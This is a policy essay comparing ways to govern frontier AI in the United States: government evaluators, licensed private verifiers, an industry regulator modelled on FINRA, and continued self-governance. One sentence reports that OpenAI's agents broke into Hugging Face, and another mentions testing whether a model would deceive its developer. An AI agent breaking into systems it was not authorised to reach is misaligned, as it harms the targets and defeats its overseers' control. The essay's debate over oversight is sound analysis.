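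| CAISSI | By agreement with the developer | Experienced, but with a small budget | Public body, now closer to the White House | Government tests, with no public pass mark |
| METR | By invitation | Strong | Takes no fee, but relies on companies to let it in | None that the industry has agreed |
| Auditor hired by 31 December under the September accord | By contract | Likely to vary | The developer chooses it | The developer's own controls |

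The AI Office looks like the best option in principle, but it has had its powers for only four months and may lack the staff to use them fully. Private auditors could grow faster than the office, but the standard they audit against is a bigger problem for them than their size.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a plan for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June. The plan would require an annual independent audit, but the auditor would mainly check whether the developer had followed its own framework, so a company with undemanding rules could pass easily. The auditor also might not check whether the public report was complete or whether the company had redacted too much. Khan suggests filing an unredacted version with a regulator, as the European Code already requires for frameworks.

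Researchers have no agreed way to measure a model's progress towards improving itself, or the risk that its developer will lose control of it. Under OpenAI's plan, the government would develop these measurements later, together with the companies being measured. Even definitions can take years. Khan points out that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still hadn't settled what counts as a reportable incident.

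The European Code already requires outside evaluation in many cases. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes its rule that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must test a model in addition to the company's own staff. But a company can skip this if the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it means that the shortage weakens the rule.

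### Three designs for outside checking

Proposals for the United States mostly follow one of three designs.

| | Government evaluators inside companies | Licensed private verifiers | Supervised self-regulatory organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | A public agency | Government sets the goals, verifiers work out the methods | The industry body, with an agency's approval |
| Who checks? | Public employees | Private firms or non-profits with a government licence | The industry body's staff or auditors |
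| Who can stop a release? | The agency, if the law lets it | A verifier, if the law makes its approval compulsory | The industry body, or the agency above it |
| Who usually pays? | Taxpayers | The developers | The developers, through fees |

The SAFE AI Act uses **government evaluators**. Khan thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry, because there are only about five frontier developers. Officials can also use classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks, though Khan warns they currently have no good system for sharing it with the people who test models.

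This design depends on the government being competent and honest, and CAISSI's lost directors and unpublished reports raise serious doubts about both. A weak evaluator may also fall behind. Under OpenAI's plan, for instance, a developer could release its model if the government missed the testing deadline, so a staff shortage would make a compulsory test effectively optional.

Supporters can reply that neither problem is inevitable. The chairs of the European safety chapter cite Britain's AI Security Institute as an example, since it recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It paid technical staff far more than government usually does, approached them directly and hired them quickly. Political interference is harder to fix with money, and a law protecting the evaluators would help only if courts and Congress enforced it.

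**Licensed verifiers.** *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that the government license private regulators for AI. The government would set the results these regulators must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper and better ways to meet the government's goals.

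The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act closely resemble this idea, as do those in California's SB 813, which Thomas described as pending in April. Under SB 813, developers could choose whether to take part, and those a verifier approved would get some protection from lawsuits. Thomas objects that a voluntary scheme can't stop competitors who stay out of it from cutting corners.

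The danger is that a verifier's customers are the companies it judges, as with the steamboat inspectors of 1838. Defenders answer that the government can revoke a bad verifier's licence. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the idea, wants verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", according to *What They're Saying*, Trahan's collection of endorsements of the July FRONTIER Act.

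Outcomes are a poor guide to how well a verifier does its job when the worst ones are rare. Suppose the government will accept a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe per model per year, and a careless verifier approves ten models that each carry a 1 percent chance. The chance of getting through the first year without a catastrophe is about 90 percent (0.99^10), and the chance of getting through five years is still about 60 percent. By then the government would probably have renewed the verifier's licence several times.

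Officials would therefore have to judge verifiers by their work. Thomas argues that this means running their own tests, so the country would pay for everything twice. But rechecking a sample may be enough. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, but 59 percent did. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants polluted less.

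That is encouraging evidence that private auditors can be honest if the audited company neither chooses nor pays them. It may not fully apply to AI, because competent teams can reasonably disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer, whereas two people measuring the same chimney should get roughly the same number. Because there are only a few developers, a verifier that offended one could also lose a large share of its future business, unless a public body assigned the work.

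**A supervised self-regulatory organisation.** Thomas would turn the Frontier Model Forum into his version of FINRA, overseen by a new federal agency. Every company above certain levels of spending, revenue or computing power would have to join. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Fees would let the organisation pay market salaries. Small changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, but the agency could suspend them later.

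In Thomas's example, a model that scores above a threshold on a test of biological risk must go through further tests before release. If the developer releases it without them, the organisation can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the organisation does nothing, the agency can sue. The agency also makes the final decisions on rules and penalties, because courts limit how much government power Congress can give to a private body.

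The main danger is that a dozen large companies would write rules to keep others out. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to train, so complying wouldn't add much to the barrier. Newcomers and their investors could also object during public comment, and the agency could reject an unfair rule.

That reply works for rules that only cost money, but a rule can exclude rivals in other ways. For example, the organisation might require developers to be able to withdraw any model after release. This could be a sensible safety rule, but it would also ban the most capable open-weight models, which compete with most board members' products. The agency would need its own experts to decide whether safety justified the rule.

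None of the three systems could start work soon after a law passed, so Khan's warning about OpenAI's plan applies to all of them: Congress can cancel state laws immediately, but training evaluators and agreeing on tests will take years. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which studies AI auditing, raised the same problem when it endorsed the July FRONTIER Act. It wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

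## What is the best case that self-governance can continue?

A prediction that AI companies will keep governing themselves depends on votes, money and politicians' incentives. It is separate from a recommendation that they do so, which depends on whether the alternatives would do more harm. A critic of the industry might expect the companies to hold off Congress for years, while a libertarian might want self-governance to last but doubt that it will.

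### Why Washington may leave developers in charge

Officials need help from the companies they would be regulating, because most experts on frontier models work for developers, which also control most of the computers that can run such models. According to an essay in Lawfare, limits on government hiring make the gap in expertise hard to close. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models also has a tiny budget compared with what the companies spend.

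The government's dependence on AI developers for expertise did not protect Anthropic in June, when the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline on evidence that outside experts found weak. Officials can block a model without knowing enough to judge whether it should be blocked, so their lack of expertise may lead to clumsy regulation rather than none.

Congress's inaction is a better reason to expect self-governance to continue. By mid-September OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and leading developers had asked for help in slowing down. Yet Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that neither party had united behind a plan. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, didn't see a solution that would get a vote. Several senators said their party's policy lunch had not covered AI regulation in any depth. If these events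 didn't lead to a serious discussion, it is hard to say what, short of a disaster, would do so.

President Trump is another obstacle to federal legislation. He called the industry's warnings a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses, and his term runs until January 2029.

But in the same post Trump wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", so he wasn't defending self-governance. A president who believes this could veto every AI bill and still decide which models people can buy.

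Democrats will control both houses of Congress from 3 January 2027. They can't legislate alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. But their committee chairs can subpoena AI companies without either, and can attach AI rules to bills that are hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

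The states haven't waited for Congress. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. In September, the laws' sponsors called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). State legislators can evidently act despite a hostile president, but their laws still let developers decide when to release a model. The prediction that self-governance can continue therefore still holds for the most important decision.

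The September accord may also help self-governance continue, because legislators who want to avoid the subject can now say that the companies have hired auditors. Fathom warns that industry self-regulation can weaken political support for binding law by "creating the appearance of accountability without its substance".

### What the industry's election money bought

AI companies and their investors also tried to elect a friendlier Congress, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The best known, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others. It opposes state AI laws and wants a single, light national standard. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million to Public First, a rival network that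 campaigns for stronger safeguards.

Spending on this scale can influence legislators in ways that election results don't show. A member of Congress who has watched a super PAC spend millions against a colleague may decide that pushing for AI safety isn't worth the risk, even if the candidate the super PAC supported lost.

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the AI super PACs backed lost. Public First called the defeats "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the super PACs were already changing tactics before the vote because of a backlash in both parties.

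These results are weaker evidence than they may seem, because Republicans lost all over the country and many of these candidates would probably have lost anyway. Digital Journal's *Big money flops as Democrats sweep US Congress* (2026) describes hundreds of millions of dollars spent for little return, but it also counts the election as a defeat for Elon Musk, whose political aims go well beyond AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that opposition to data centres helped shape important races, but a voter angry about a data centre next door may not care who tests frontier models. Still, Lawfare's essay reports that 80 percent of American adults want government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows, so politicians who support regulation have less to fear from voters than from donors.

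### The man with the red flag

The case for continued self-governance starts with the danger of regulating too early. In 1865 the British Parliament required somebody carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle. It also limited these vehicles to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns, so the 60-mile journey from London to Brighton would take at least 15 hours.

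*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that legislators had real accidents in mind. Steam engines weighing up to 14 tons were using narrow lanes and had killed people. Railway companies and operators of horse-drawn carriages had also lobbied hard for limits because they didn't want the competition. One member of Parliament objected that slow engines would obstruct traffic more than fast ones and suggested ten miles an hour might be better than two.

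Parliament had written the law for heavy steam engines, but the law covered every vehicle that moved without animal power. When engineers on the Continent began building cars that weighed about a ton, British drivers had to treat them like 14-ton engines. Parliament didn't free light cars from the walking escort until 1896, when it also raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

Lindsey sees a similar weakness in SB 1047, the California AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had projected that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. On that projection, the bill would have stopped covering models of that size once they cost $100 million or less to train.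 A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but lowering the dollar threshold would have required a new law.

Legislators tied both the Red Flag Acts and SB 1047 to the machines they knew, so the Acts covered too much and SB 1047 would soon have covered too little. A defender of self-governance can fairly say that a company would have noticed such a mistake and rewritten its own rule within months.

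Lindsey repeats the common claim that Britain lost its early lead in cars because of the Red Flag Acts, but says in a footnote that proving it is beyond the article's scope. Two of Lindsey's other examples, the steamboat act of 1838 and the food and drug laws of 1906, are early laws that were too weak. Lindsey concludes that AI needs expert regulators, regular review of the rules and protection against industry influence, which is an argument for better law.

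It also matters whether people can undo a mistake. Britain could repeal a bad traffic law, although it took 31 years. But if a rule comes too late to stop a model from causing an irreversible disaster, changing the law afterward won't undo the harm. That risk is a reason not to wait for complete evidence, but it doesn't justify strict rules for every model. CSIS describes American states as laboratories testing several approaches, so legislators elsewhere can learn from one state's mistake instead of repeating it.

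### Expertise and speed

Private experts know the technology, so they could write better rules than legislators. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Private Standards-Based Approach to AI Governance*, call voluntary standards the most promising "second-best" approach when ideal governance is out of reach. They want companies and outsiders to draft the standards together in an open process, and cite the success of such standards in governing earlier digital technologies.

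Companies had a commercial reason to follow many of those earlier standards. A laptop maker that ignores the Wi-Fi standard loses customers at once because its laptops can't connect to Wi-Fi networks, but an AI developer that ignores a safety standard can sell its model sooner. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* therefore recommends using developers' expertise to inform federal rules but says that "those who might benefit from weak oversight" can't write the rules that bind them. Developers' expertise is a good reason to let them advise on a test, but not to let them judge their own results.

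In a passage that City Journal quotes, Gavoor warns that regulatory text "ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". Computing thresholds are a good example. *Beyond Training* explains that developers can make a model more capable by letting it do more computing each time it answers. A capability that would otherwise need 10^26 operations of training might then need only 10^24. The European AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25, so such a model could fall below the threshold.

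Legislators can keep a law from going out of date by putting a general duty in the statute and letting an agency update the tests. An August 2026 essay from the Cato Institute suggests matching the procedure to what is at stake. Experts could revise technical standards continuously, while an order to block a model would require a much more extensive process. Companies' own rules also go out of date, and companies can weaken them as quickly as they can update them.

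### Who can afford to comply?

Every safety rule costs money to follow, and a large company can spread that cost over more sales. The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025) reports that legal fees for even a small task, such as updating a privacy policy, can take about 10 percent of a start-up's monthly budget. Lindsey recounts that the largest meatpackers opposed federal inspection at first in 1906, but supported it once the public had lost confidence in their meat and Congress had agreed that taxpayers would pay the inspectors. Smaller competitors still had to meet the new requirements.

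The cost of compliance is a strong objection to broad AI laws, but a weak one to laws that cover only the largest developers. The main duties in California and New York apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If complying cost such a company $5 million a year, that would be less than 1 percent of its revenue. A start-up below the threshold would spend nothing directly, though it might pay more for a model it rents from a regulated company.

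Self-governance also favours incumbents. Large developers run the industry forum that decides what counts as good practice, and they read the White House's unpublished testing framework before most smaller companies could. Under a public law, start-ups can at least see the rules and object to them.

### The danger of a powerful state

A government that can approve or block models might use that power for its own ends. It could demand a model that helps it watch its critics, or delay approving models from a company whose owners support the other party. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and could do so because it was a private company that set its own terms. Refusing would have been much harder if it had needed a licence from the same government to sell its products. This is probably the best reason to leave some decisions with developers,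 and it gets stronger as models become more capable.

Anthropic's experience also shows the limits of that protection. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the Commerce Department later took its best product off the market. Without an AI statute, officials were free to improvise. A company that fears officials will abuse their power needs published criteria, deadlines and a quick appeal to a court, which only legislators can reliably provide.

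Private power over AI can be dangerous too. The public can't vote out Anthropic's founders or its board. The argument from state power therefore supports dividing control between companies, agencies and courts. It is a much stronger argument for the developers' right to refuse particular uses of their models than for letting them judge alone whether a model is safe to release.

### Rivalry with China

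House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies "can self-police", and that a moratorium would make America "lose our edge to China". For example, models that find software flaws are useful for attack as well as defence. If Chinese developers built the best ones first, their government could exploit weaknesses in American systems before anyone fixed them. A law that slowed only American companies would then increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

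Chinese developers face binding rules, although people who argue this way often assume they don't. Since August 2023, China's interim measures have covered any company that offers a generative AI service to the public on the mainland. If the service could influence public opinion, the company has to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities, who in practice expect this before launch. An official technical document from 2024 lists 31 risks and calls for companies to test for them with at least 2,000 questions. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

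A Chinese company needs something close to official consent before it launches a chatbot at home, which no American statute requires. But the Chinese tests deal largely with political content, discrimination and privacy. China's interim measures also exempt research and services that a company doesn't offer to the mainland public, so a developer could build and use a dangerous model internally without being subject to them. So although Chinese rules are stricter than American ones about what a public chatbot says, they may well be looser about catastrophic risk.

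In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of it through websites and apps. The draft is narrower than the US order of June, which treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 over the internet as an export. It is meant more to keep control of technology than to make models safe.

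How much an American law would help China depends on the law. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. A 45-day review before release would take up a quarter of that lead if developers could do no other work in the meantime. But they could run their own tests on the model during the review and use it to build the next one, so the loss would be smaller. Publishing a safety framework takes almost no time, while a long pause by American companies alone could eliminate the entire lead.

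Some rules would protect America's lead over China. Of the commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023, they scored worst on securing model weights. If Chinese spies can steal a model, an American company that rushes to finish it also helps China. Rivalry with China is therefore a good argument against a long pause by American companies alone, but it is also a good argument for making security standards compulsory instead of leaving security to the companies.

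### Models that anyone can download

Many of the most capable downloadable models come from China, and they are only months behind the best closed ones. Their developers can't monitor or withdraw them once people have copies. *Beyond Training* examines 20 ways to govern models while they run, and finds that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. But controls that work through a provider's platform don't work on a model somebody runs at home, and users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its built-in safeguards.

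A defender of self-governance can argue that licensing burdens domestic companies and achieves little if a free model from another country will soon do whatever the licensed one does. A national law can stop a domestic developer from publishing weights, but it can't recall copies from millions of computers or bind a developer abroad.

Voluntary promises have a worse version of the same gap. Anthropic's safety framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or the people who download its models. A legislature can at least regulate companies in its territory that host downloadable models or rent out computers to run them. It can also require DNA suppliers to screen orders, which makes a model's advice on biological weapons less useful. Neither measure would stop a foreign government or a determined user with good hardware.

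Even a delay of a few months can be useful. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos gave selected companies time to start repairing their systems. A review of closed models could also provide time, as long as somebody used it to prepare. Downloadable models are a reason to invest in such defences and seek international agreements, but not to prefer company promises to law.

The table sorts the arguments about what should happen by how far they support leaving developers in charge.

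| Argument | Does it support leaving developers in charge? | What law would still be reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| Early rules are badly aimed | Only where a mistake would be small and reversible | Narrow rules with regular reviews |
| Companies know the technology best | For technical advice, but not for judging compliance | A legal duty, with tests that outside experts help to write |
| Technology outruns statutes | No | General duties, with details that an agency can update |
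| Compliance favours large companies | No, if the law covers only large companies | Revenue thresholds |
| Governments may abuse control over AI | Yes, for refusing particular uses | Published criteria, deadlines and appeals |
| China may take the lead | Only against long pauses by one country | Transparency, testing and security standards |
| Anyone can run downloadable models | No, because promises don't reach them either | Security, screening and international agreements |

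### What defenders of self-regulation propose

The law professor Aram Gavoor argues in *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026) that self-regulation will be a main way of governing AI in the United States in the near term, because the alternatives are weak. Congress is slow and divided. Recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier to challenge federal agencies, and courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Presidents keep changing federal AI policy, and the states write a patchwork of rules.

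The more demanding schemes in Gavoor's article rely on enforceable rulebooks, audits and penalties, such as losing a certificate or access to a market, rather than on public trust in promises. Members would get fair procedures, and companies would share only limited information because antitrust law is the main constraint. Gavoor thinks companies would find such a scheme worth paying for. The federal government could strengthen the scheme by buying AI preferentially from companies that meet the scheme's benchmarks. Congress could later write the successful parts into law and override conflicting state rules.

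That is a serious plan, and much stronger than the September accord. But government purchasing power and eventual legislation are important parts of it, so it would probably become co-regulation if it worked. City Journal recommends Gavoor's article to every technology executive, but it also says that AI needs to be regulated and calls the momentum for new rules "likely unstoppable". It ends by imagining an industry body with powers granted by Congress.

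City Journal also suggests the industry may still have some time, because Congress didn't create the Federal Aviation Administration until about 50 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. But Congress first regulated aviation in 1926, only 23 years after the flight, so the 50-year figure overstates the delay.

Juan Londoño, the Cato Institute's technology analyst, wrote that the accord is "in many ways a positive step" but leaves other questions unanswered. Four days earlier, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026), he had accepted that a federal AI law could help both consumers and industry, provided that it replaced the state laws. His main worry is a costly and confusing patchwork of state laws, and one well-drafted federal statute would address it.

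Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Gavoor's plan would partly meet both objections.

Developers seldom defend pure self-governance any more. By July, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three want independent testing and an American-led body, though they disagree about the US government's role in it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Google and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also favour an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees US stockbrokers.

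Cato's August essay warns that such a regulator wouldn't stay private for long, citing the SEC's growing control over the stockbrokers' body. An AI version could shut a company out of a market worth billions, so courts would insist on close federal supervision, which would bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. The essay therefore proposes several smaller private evaluators, each under an agency that already knows the subject, such as the health department for biological risks. The evaluators would test and audit models, but a federal agency would have to issue any order suspending a release, or review it before it took effect.
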